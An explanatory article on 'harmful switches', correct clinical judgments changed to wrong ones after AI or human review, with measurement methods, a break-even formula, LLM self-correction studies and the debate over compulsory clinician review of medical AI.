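# Harmful switching when clinicians and AI systems review each other's judgments

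## What a harmful switch is and how it is measured

A harmful switch is a change from a correct judgment to an incorrect one after a second opinion. For example, a radiologist might correctly report a chest scan as normal. An artificial intelligence (AI) system then marks a lesion on the same scan, with a confidence score of 94%. The radiologist looks again, finds a faint shadow at the marked spot and changes the report. As a result, a healthy patient goes for an unnecessary biopsy.

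Hospitals and airlines set up second opinions to correct wrong first judgments. The same reviews also cause harmful switches, in which a correct judgment is changed to a wrong one, and both often happen to the same people on the same day. A review improves accuracy only if it produces more corrections than harmful switches, so anyone who wants to know whether it helps has to count the two separately.

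### Four outcomes and two rates

The first judgment is the decision a person or an AI system makes before the review. The reviewer is the person or system whose later opinion can change that decision. Once a better source of truth is available, such as a biopsy result or a panel of experts, every case falls into one of four cells.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, filled the cells with real counts. Twenty-six British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, saw advice from a simulated computer system, and could then revise what they had written. The simulator's advice was correct 70% of the time. The 520 prescriptions came out like this:

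| | Final judgment right | Final judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgment right** | Right to right: 235 | Right to wrong (harmful switch): 27 |
| **First judgment wrong** | Wrong to right (beneficial switch): 68 | Wrong to wrong: 190 |

The harmful-switch rate, *h*, is the number of harmful switches divided by the number of correct first judgments. Here, *h* is 27 / (235 + 27), or 10.3%. The beneficial-switch rate, *b*, is the number of beneficial switches divided by the number of incorrect first judgments. Here, *b* is 68 / (68 + 190), or 26.4%.

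The denominators differ because a doctor can only lose a correct answer that he or she already had. Comparing the two rates directly ignores this difference, which matters little in Goddard's sample because about half of the first prescriptions were right. But if radiologists have read 9,500 of 10,000 scans correctly, an *h* of 1% changes 95 correct readings to wrong ones, while a *b* of 10% corrects only 50.

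Researchers also divide the same harmful switches by other things, and the results can look like different findings. All of these figures describe Goddard's 27 switches:

| Harmful switches as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 520 prescriptions | 5.2% |
| The 262 correct first prescriptions (*h*) | 10.3% |
| The 156 pieces of wrong advice | 17.3% |
| The 95 switches in either direction between right and wrong | 28.4% |

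Goddard counts all 156 pieces of wrong advice as opportunities for a harmful switch. That seems too many, because some of the wrong advice must have reached doctors whose first prescription was already wrong.

A change counts as harmful or beneficial only if it replaces an acceptable answer with a bad one or a bad answer with an acceptable one. The doctors changed 117 prescriptions, and 95 of those changes met this condition. The other 22 replaced one acceptable prescription with another or one bad prescription with another.

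### Changing one's mind and overruling someone else

Two rather different events end up in the right-to-wrong cell. In one, a person gives a correct answer, hears a second opinion and abandons the answer. In the other, the person never wavers, but somebody with more authority, or simply a later place in the queue, decides otherwise. Four arrangements recur in the research:

| Arrangement | First judgment | Reviewer | Final answer |
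|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system advises a clinician | Clinician | AI system | Same clinician |
| A clinician challenges an AI system | AI system | Clinician | Same AI system |
| A human checks an AI system's first read | AI system | Clinician | Reviewing clinician |
| Two humans disagree and a third decides | First reader | Second reader, then the third | Third reader |

A switch is a change of mind when the same clinician or AI system answers again, although for a language model this only means that it outputs a different diagnosis after the challenge. If another party makes the final decision, the switch is an overruling. A hospital might prevent changes of mind by altering when or how clinicians see the advice. To prevent overruling, it would have to examine who has the authority to decide and whether the first party's reasons ever reach that person.

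The last arrangement in the table, double reading, is standard in many breast-screening programmes. Two readers judge the same mammogram, and if they disagree, one or more further readers arbitrate and decide whether the woman comes back for tests. Whether the arbitration produces a harmful switch depends on which reader counts as first. For example, one reader may correctly see no cancer while the other suspects one, and the arbiter may side with the reader who suspects cancer. This is a harmful switch if the correct reader went first, but if the correct reader went second, no switch has occurred, because the ruling leaves a wrong first judgment in place.

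### Recording the answer before and after

The most direct way to measure switching is to record a person's answer, show them the advice, and record their answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure.

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to sort hoarse patients into seven diagnostic categories from voice recordings and basic clinical information. One to two weeks later, the clinicians saw each case again, along with their first answer and a card showing an AI model's category, and could change their answer. They abandoned 43 of 398 correct first answers (*h* = 10.8%) and corrected 99 of 402 incorrect ones (*b* = 24.6%).

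The published percentages imply that the model's category was wrong in 28 of those 43 harmful switches. In the other 15, the model agreed with the clinician's correct initial category but the clinician changed the answer anyway, so wrong advice about the category cannot explain them. People revise their answers when they look at a case twice, and a before-and-after record includes these revisions along with any that the AI caused.

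Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and use the 15 as a baseline. Clinicians abandoned 5.1% of their correct answers when the model agreed with them, but adopted the model's wrong category in 23.5% of the cases (24 of 102) where they had been right and the model wrong. The gap suggests that the card influenced clinicians, but it probably overstates how much. The cases the model got wrong were also harder for clinicians, whose unaided accuracy was 38.6% on those cases and 55.2% on the rest. Clinicians would likely change their answers more often on hard cases even without a card. Hou and colleagues call for a control group that reviews its answers a second time without AI, which would show how much of the switching is due to the card.

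Some researchers address the problem by defining harm more narrowly. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a randomised trial with pathologists, counts a harm only if the unassisted diagnosis was right, the AI prediction was wrong, the pathologist adopted that prediction, and the final diagnosis was wrong. Under the same rule, 24 of the 43 harmful switches in the hoarseness study would still count. This narrower count comes closer to measuring the effect of the wrong advice, though the wider count is the right one for measuring how decisions changed.

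*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measure reliance by counting only cases where the person and the AI system initially disagree, since a person who agrees with the advice from the start may or may not be relying on it. Restricting the denominator this way gives figures like the 24 out of 102 above, which measure how well people resist wrong advice. *h* also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the model were more accurate, fewer clinicians with correct answers would receive wrong advice, and *h* would fall even if the clinicians were just as easy to mislead.

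The "switch fraction", which Raees and Papangelis found in eight of their 22 studies, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI system's answer. It is less useful for measuring harmful switches because it counts moves to right and wrong answers together. In the hoarseness study it was 151 of 429, or 35%. Of those 151 moves, 94 were to a right answer and 57 to a wrong one, and in 33 of the 57 the clinician had already been wrong.

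### Comparing groups

Another method needs only one answer per person per case. Researchers compare the accuracy of readers shown right advice with that of readers shown wrong advice, or the accuracy of readers with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestions were incorrect. This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it does not show that any particular reader gave up a right answer, because no first answers were recorded. Some readers may have looked at the AI output before forming their own view.

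Average accuracy also doesn't show how many judgments changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI. Their average accuracy was 90.09% without it and 90.61% with it, a gain of 52 correct judgments per 10,000. That gain could come from 52 corrected errors and no harmful switches, or from 400 corrected errors and 348 harmful switches.

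The data came from three experimental designs, and they differ in how close they get to an individual switch:

- 159 radiologists read one set of patients with AI and another set without it, so no case has two answers to compare.
- 33 radiologists read the same patients under both conditions in separate sessions. A difference between the two answers might come from the AI or from the radiologist's ordinary inconsistency.
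- 35 radiologists received AI help on a second review of the same 50 patients, which, as Martin notes, combines access to AI with repeat exposure.

A study can also collect answers before and after the advice but fail to count individual switches in its analysis. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) collected both sets of answers from 94 radiographers and radiography students who looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand, but it inferred the direction of switching from each group's accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy dropped by 9.6 percentage points. That is a net figure, so the number of students who gave up a right answer remains unknown.

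### Tracing a case through a workflow

Outside experiments, researchers mostly have to work from records. For a mammogram, they can compare each decision, from the first reader through the second reader and the arbiter to the final recall decision, with what doctors later found. If the records are complete, they show whether a correct decision became an incorrect one, at which step, and on whose authority.

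When an arbiter overrules the first reader, that does not show that either of them changed their mind. The arbiter may never have shared the first reader's opinion, and the first reader may still hold it. Only the before-and-after method shows when an individual had the right answer and then abandoned it.

Some mistakes also take longer to detect than others. Recalling a healthy woman for tests is shown to be a mistake within weeks, but when an arbiter cancels a correct recall, the mistake may surface only as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose from symptoms between a negative screen and the next screen. Follow-up that stops too early will miss some of the worst harmful switches. Many trials also publish only programme-wide totals, such as the number of interval cancers in each arm, so readers can't trace what happened in individual cases.

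### What counts as right

Every method depends on a standard of correctness, and some standards are more reliable than others. Hou and colleagues used direct examination of the larynx, with tissue samples for suspected cancers. Martin averaged the probabilities that five expert radiologists assigned to each finding and treated an average above 50% as a positive diagnosis. The same cut-off applied to the participants' probabilities. With a cut-off like this, a radiologist's move from 45% to 55% counts as a switch, but a larger move from 55% to 95% does not.

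Prescriptions are harder to mark. Three outside experts checked a sample of 20 of Goddard's markings and agreed with 85% of them, so the disagreement was large compared with the effect, which appeared in 5.2% of cases. Some doctors also named the right drug but left out the dose. If such a doctor then added the correct dose, Goddard scored the first answer as wrong. If the doctor instead followed advice with an incorrect dose, Goddard scored the first answer as right. This rule suits a study of which way advice pushes people, but scoring all these first answers the same way would have produced either fewer harmful switches or fewer beneficial ones.

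### Automation bias and errors without a switch

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues used as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to commission errors, which are acting on a wrong machine recommendation although other evidence contradicts it, and omission errors, which are missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

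An omission error need not involve a switch. A pilot who relies on a warning light may fail to notice a falling fuel gauge because the light stays dark, but that pilot never had a correct judgment to give up. A radiologist who correctly suspects a nodule, sees that the AI system has marked nothing, and drops the suspicion makes both an omission error and a harmful switch. A count of harmful switches will therefore miss some of the damage from automation bias. It will also include cases that don't involve machines, such as a junior doctor who gives up a correct judgment because a confident senior colleague disagrees.

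A harmful switch can result from sound reasoning. If an AI system is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements with a clinician, and the clinician cannot tell which five it gets wrong, deferring to it is sensible but will still produce some harmful switches.

The direction of a mistake determines which patients it affects. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. The radiologist who changed a correct normal reading to a lesion lowered specificity, and the one who dropped a real nodule lowered sensitivity. A single review can raise one measure and lower the other. Among the clinicians in the hoarseness study, sensitivity for cancerous and precancerous lesions rose from 53.9% to 75.0% after they saw the card, while specificity fell from 90.6% to 88.1%.

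## When a second judgment adds accuracy and when it removes it

In the hoarseness study, clinicians changed 99 wrong answers to right ones and 43 right answers to wrong ones, but only about half of their 800 first answers had been right. If 640 had been right and the clinicians had made both kinds of change at the same rates as in the study, they would have corrected about 39 wrong answers and abandoned about 69 right ones, so switching would have lowered their accuracy.

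### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of first judgments that are correct. After a review, the correct final judgments come from two sources. Some were right at the start and survived the review, and these make up *p*(1 − *h*) of all cases. Others were wrong until the review corrected them, which adds (1 − *p*)*b*. So:

accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Accuracy before the review was *p*. Subtracting it leaves the change that the review makes:

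change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*

The change is positive when (1 − *p*)*b* is larger than *ph*. Dividing both sides by *h*(1 − *p*) gives the break-even condition:

*b* / *h* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct first judgments for every wrong one. When a radiologist reads four scans correctly for every one misread, a review helps only if its beneficial-switch rate is more than four times its harmful-switch rate.

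Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases, correcting half of the wrong first judgments (*b* = 50%) and spoiling a tenth of the right ones (*h* = 10%). If 800 first judgments were right, the reviewer corrects 100 and spoils 80, for a net gain of 20 correct judgments. If 900 were right, the same reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 90, for a net loss of 40.

| Correct first judgments, of 1,000 | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change | Break-even *h* if *b* stays at 50% |
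|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50 | +200 | 50% |
| 800 | 100 | 80 | +20 | 12.5% |
| 900 | 50 | 90 | −40 | 5.6% |
| 950 | 25 | 95 | −70 | 2.6% |
| 990 | 5 | 99 | −94 | 0.5% |

Review leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy is *b*/(*b* + *h*), where *b* is the share of wrong judgments that review corrects and *h* is the share of correct judgments that it makes wrong. This break-even point is 83.3% for this reviewer, and would be about 72% for Goddard's general practitioners and about 70% for the hoarseness clinicians. Both groups started near 50%, well below their break-even points, so they had plenty of room to gain.

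The limit still applies to repeated reviews of the same kind. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models a language model repeatedly revising its answer and shows that accuracy converges on *b*/(*b* + *h*) if the two rates stay constant. In the example above, a starting accuracy of 90% drops to 86% after one review and 84.4% after two.

Language models show the effect clearly because researchers can log thousands of answers before and after a revision. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested models that reconsidered their answers without new information. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because it had started at 89% and had few wrong answers to correct. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B,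 working on school arithmetic problems, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers but changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had started at only 17%.

The two rates also depend on who reviews whom. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems that Llama had already answered alone. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Reitich reversed the roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

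The table holds *b* and *h* fixed as *p* rises, but with real reviewers they may change. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest model answered 94% of questions correctly but corrected only 16.7% of its own errors, compared with 26.8% and 29.1% for two weaker models. One plausible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones. The value of *h* can also fall, because a reviewer who knows that the first judgment is nearly always right might overrule it less often. Much of the dispute over compulsory checks is about whether clinicians actually do this.

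### When one mistake costs more than another

So far every wrong answer has counted the same. Suppose instead that an average harmful switch does λ times as much damage as an average beneficial switch prevents. The condition then becomes:

*b* / *h* > λ × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Zhang proposes a similar weight for model revisions, though the experiments set it to 1. For the reviewer with *b* = 50% and *h* = 10%, a λ of 4 lowers the break-even accuracy from 83% to 56%, and a λ of 0.25 raises it to 95%.

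In cancer screening, a review makes cheap and expensive mistakes in both directions, so it is easier to price each one. Imagine a review of 10,000 mammograms with these results:

| Effect of the review | Women | Value if one missed cancer equals 20 needless recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the first reader missed | 5 | +100 |
| Cancels a needless recall | 20 | +20 |
| Dismisses a cancer the first reader found | 1 | −20 |
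| Adds a needless recall | 60 | −60 |

The review makes 25 beneficial switches and 61 harmful ones, so accuracy falls. But if a missed cancer is counted as 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the review comes out 40 points ahead. It would break even at a ratio of 10. The same 20-to-1 weighting heavily penalizes a reviewer who mostly cancels recalls, because one wrongly dismissed cancer offsets the benefit of 20 correct cancellations.

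Any such weight is a value judgment, but it has to be consistent with other decisions. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* links the weight to the level of risk that justifies acting. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure once the risk of cancer exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. By the same formula, a doctor who acts at a 5% risk treats a miss as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary procedure.

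Screening practice offers another estimate of how missed cancers weigh against false alarms. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, had 21 Dutch radiologists score their suspicion of cancer during normal work, then used 40,829 of those readings to predict the effect of a different threshold. Calling 10 more mammograms per 1,000 abnormal would find 0.29 more cancers, or one for about every 34 extra abnormal readings. Calling 10 fewer abnormal would miss 0.65 more cancers, or one for about every 15 abnormal readings avoided. If the current threshold is right, a missed cancer is worse than roughly 14 false alarms but not as bad as 33. Some abnormal readings never lead to a recall, so the number of needless recalls per cancer is probably lower than these figures. The figures also don't transfer easily to other countries. The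 Dutch programme recalls 2.3% of women, while van der Waal and colleagues cite American studies that put the best rate at 7–9% or 12–14%.

### Errors that both parties make

Reviewers can't correct mistakes they would make themselves. Suppose a first reader and a reviewer each get 900 of 1,000 cases right. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer knows the right answer in 90 of the first reader's 100 wrong cases. If they trained together and both misread the same 60 cases, the reviewer knows the right answer in only 40, so the highest possible *b* falls from 90% to 40%.

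Shared errors also limit the harm a reviewer can do, because the reviewer now disagrees with 40 correct first judgments instead of 90. But they also limit the possible gain. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach 99% accuracy with unrelated errors and 94% with shared ones. If the reviewer's answer always replaces the first, accuracy stays at 90% in both cases. A second reader of equal skill adds accuracy only if someone can tell, at least some of the time, which of the two is right.

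A doctor and a chatbot can share errors even though they learned medicine in different ways. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may describe the patient in terms that favour it. The chatbot then agrees, and the doctor mistakes its agreement for independent confirmation.

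The review itself can also produce shared errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A test of how many AI errors clinicians avoid when working alone will therefore overstate how many they catch as reviewers, so the relevant *b* is the one measured after they have seen the AI's answer.

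### Why confidence may not help

A hospital might let reviewers overturn a judgment only when they feel sure, which would block some beneficial switches and some harmful ones. If reviewers feel just as sure when they are wrong as when they are right, the rule blocks both in the same proportion and leaves *b*/*h* unchanged. In the earlier example with 900 correct first judgments, blocking half of all switches would cut the loss from 40 correct answers to 20, while cancelling the review would cut it to zero.

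The rule can turn the loss into a gain only if it blocks a larger share of harmful switches than of beneficial ones. If it let through 80% of the 50 beneficial switches and 30% of the 90 harmful ones, the review would correct 40 wrong answers and make 27 correct answers wrong.

The first party's confidence can serve the same purpose by determining which cases get reviewed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives the algebra for a model that revises only its low-confidence answers. Here, *b* is the share of wrong answers that trigger a revision multiplied by the share of those that the revision corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that trigger a revision multiplied by the share of those that the revision makes wrong. Low confidence helps to the extent that it picks out wrong answers more often than right ones. In exploratory tests by Zhang, a learned filter of this kind raised one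 model's accuracy from 80.8% to 86.0%, where revising every answer would have lowered it to 72.3%. For another model, the filter left accuracy at 56%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 84%.

A reviewer can notice an error without knowing the right answer. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. When a clinician has good reason for doubt, ordering another test may be safer than substituting a second guess.

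### The dispute over compulsory review

Under most official guidance, an AI system recommends and a clinician approves. In *Clinician in the loop*, a 2026 analysis in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, defended the arrangement to Axios, saying "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

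*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues the opposite. It claims that AI alone will probably outperform both doctors and doctors using AI at five cognitive tasks, including taking a history and choosing tests. It also argues that once AI is consistently better, having humans correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Two of the co-authors have commercial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

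Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors too, and that a correction becomes more likely to be an error as the AI improves. The formula supports this base-rate argument. At 99.9% accuracy, the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches half of those errors still lowers accuracy if they also overturn more than about one in 2,000 of the AI's correct answers.

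*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports a study in which GPT-4 alone reached a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using the same model. A similar loss occurred outside medicine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether statements were lies were right 76% of the time, even with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, so they must have gone against at least 15% of the model's correct judgments.

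These results make the essay's prediction credible for tasks where AI is much more accurate than doctors, but they mostly compare averages. They don't show whether *h* was high because doctors can't recognise a good answer or because the experiment gave them no reason to trust it. A doctor who had watched a system get 2,000 cases right might leave its answers unchanged more often than one who started using it an hour ago. Emanuel and colleagues doubt this, citing algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the topic and is strongest among experts.

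The value of *p* in a real clinic is also uncertain. Nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, so the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven." Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that better performance on measurable steps does not necessarily make patients healthier. In a Kenyan primary-care trial, an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of real-world studies and exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

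Showing that *p* is very high takes a lot of checking. According to a rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), it takes about 3/*q* audited cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases, and the auditors need to check them against a source more reliable than the doctor whose review the hospital wants to drop.

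### Too many overrides or too few

Toro-Tobon and colleagues' analysis in *The BMJ* also criticises compulsory review, but for almost the opposite reason. They describe an endocrinologist who sees a benign cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may mean needless care, while overriding it means extra documentation, a conversation to justify skipping the biopsy, and legal exposure if the tool was right. They argue that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can't also reliably detect errors in complex AI systems.

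A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), similarly says that time pressure and automation bias reduce many reviews to cursory approvals. Better AI may make this worse. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Whether reviewers check the evidence seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected a wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they didn't look.

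According to the *JAMA* essay, doctors will override AI too often, while according to *The BMJ* analysis, they will miss its errors. A doctor who approves everything has a *b* and an *h* of zero and can't lower the AI's accuracy, but the hospital pays for a check that does nothing and may skip other precautions because of it. A doctor who overrides freely can lower accuracy. The same doctor can do both, approving wrong answers that look ordinary and rejecting right ones that look strange. This combination of low *b* and high *h* is the worst possible. Removing the doctor is one remedy, and others are giving the doctor fewer cases, more time or better information about where the system fails.

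Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) offer a way to choose between such remedies. They map two properties, the relative accuracy of clinician and AI and whether their errors complement each other, onto four working arrangements. Applied to the same two properties, the break-even formula suggests the following:

| | Errors mostly differ | Errors mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | The clinician could correct many errors, but only by leaving most right answers alone. Reviewing the AI's known weak spots makes more sense than reviewing everything. | The clinician can correct little and may still spoil right answers. Accuracy alone doesn't justify a review. |
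| **Clinician more accurate** | The AI can point out what the clinician missed, and the clinician should decide. | The AI adds little accuracy, though it might save time. |

Most of the dispute concerns the top row. The *JAMA* essay's evidence is mainly about which party is more accurate and much less about how far their errors overlap.

### What the clinician may know that the AI does not

Clinicians often have information that the AI system lacks. A doctor can see that the patient is confused, or remember that last year's scan looked the same. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* cites this situational awareness as a reason AI can't yet replace clinicians. Private information raises *b* because it lets clinicians catch errors that the AI could not have avoided. Experiments with written cases mostly remove this advantage, since both parties read the same text, so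 they may well underestimate how large *b* is in practice.

But the argument supports a review only where the clinician knows more than the AI system. A radiologist who reads the same image with the same referral note has little information that the system lacks. Knowing the patient can also cause a harmful switch, as when a doctor who remembers a patient as anxious dismisses a correct warning about chest pain. Where the clinician's extra information is easy to record, giving it to the AI would raise *p* directly.

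### When the patients change

An AI system that did well at one hospital may do worse at another, or after a new scanner arrives, and its average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a system gets 98% of 900 routine cases right and 60% of 100 unusual ones, for an average of 94.2%. A reviewer with *b* = 50% and *h* = 10% who checked all 1,000 cases would cause a net loss of 65 correct answers. The same reviewer would produce a net gain of 14 by checking only the unusual cases. If the hospital starts receiving many more unusual patients, reviewing every case could become worthwhile, but the hospital could not tell this from the old average.

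Clinicians can be a useful check when an AI system's reliability changes, provided they notice the change. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

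The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first stage, when the AI was working normally, to about 58% in the last, when all its answers were wrong. Compared with following the AI every time, their judgment lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the first stage and raised it by about 58 in the last. On those figures, physician review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about 13% of cases. This is a rough estimate from a laboratory task with an unusually abrupt failure, and 38% of the participants were still in training. A hospital that regularly audits a sample of results might detect such a failure sooner, without the routine loss of accuracy.

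### Who answers for the decision

In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions no matter how accurate AI becomes. They say an AI system can't accept risk or take responsibility for an outcome, and that someone has to weigh each patient's circumstances.

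The formula scores decisions against a right answer, so it doesn't apply to decisions that don't have one. For example, whether an 85-year-old should have an operation that might add a year of life but would require weeks in hospital depends on what the patient wants. If a clinician changes the AI's recommendation after asking the patient, the change doesn't count as a harmful or a beneficial switch.

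When a question has a right answer, such as whether a lump is cancerous, holding reviewers accountable doesn't make them more accurate. It may distort the review, as in the thyroid example, where overriding the tool carries most of the legal risk. In a 2024 policy, the US Federation of State Medical Boards nonetheless holds that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*).

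Accountability also doesn't require a clinician to decide every case again. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports a proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel to license autonomous clinical AI much as states license doctors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Price's view that hospitals should give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and that regulators should eventually evaluate AI systems on how well they work without constant supervision. Under either plan, patients would still need somebody to hold responsible when the system fails.

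### What the law requires

The law requires some reviews whether or not they improve accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that under Articles 14 and 26(2) a facility must designate qualified people with the authority and technical means to intervene. It also tells facilities to guard against automation bias.

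These duties concern the people and means of oversight but set no minimum for *b* or maximum for *h*. A hospital could appoint qualified reviewers, give them an override button and still end up with less accurate diagnoses. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Knowledge and time should raise the ratio of *b* to *h*. Authority and the ability to intervene raise both rates, so without knowledge and time they could do more harm than good.

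Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that it can introduce errors of its own. By that standard, a review that introduces more errors than it corrects would fail unless the errors it corrects are much worse. They also distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs in real time from those who look for patterns across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. A senior radiologist who audits a sample of scans each week and can suspend the system would not overturn correct readings for individual patients, but would be too late to help patients whose scans the system had already misread.

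## Experiments on clinicians who read images with AI advice

In most experiments with medical images, the AI system acts as the reviewer. A clinician looks at an X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of skin, sees the AI system's assessment, and decides. Few researchers count individual harmful switches in these experiments. They usually publish accuracy with and without the advice, which is enough to calculate the minimum number of harmful switches. If the same readers' accuracy on the same cases falls from 70% to 50% with the advice, they must have changed at least 20 of every 70 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some wrong answers.

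### Radiographers and a weak AI system

In an experiment with X-rays of the arm and hand, Rainey and colleagues chose an AI system that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each received three examinations at random. For every image, they first said whether they saw an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output, and answered again. After the last image, they saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination, with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI classified one abnormal limb as normal with 99.3% confidence.

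| Participants' accuracy | Before advice | After heatmap | After verdict | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: everyone | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| AI right: students | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| AI right: radiographers | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| AI wrong: everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| AI wrong: students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| AI wrong: radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

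Before any advice, both groups did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. This left more correct answers that the wrong advice could change. In the hoarseness study, by contrast, the cases that the model got wrong were also harder for the clinicians.

Students said that the heatmap changed their mind 23.5% of the time and that the verdict did so 32.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for radiographers. Although the radiographers switched less often, they gained slightly more from right verdicts and lost less to wrong ones, which suggests that they were more selective about when to switch. The evidence for this is weak because the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition.

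None of these figures is a harmful-switch rate. Participants gave 746 first answers, one per image, but only 245 final answers, one per examination, so the two can't be paired to count individual switches. By the final answer, participants had also seen every view of the limb, which may account for part of the 13.4-point gain and may have hidden part of the harm from wrong verdicts. The survey asked for another answer after participants had seen all the images but before they saw the verdict, but Rainey and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis.

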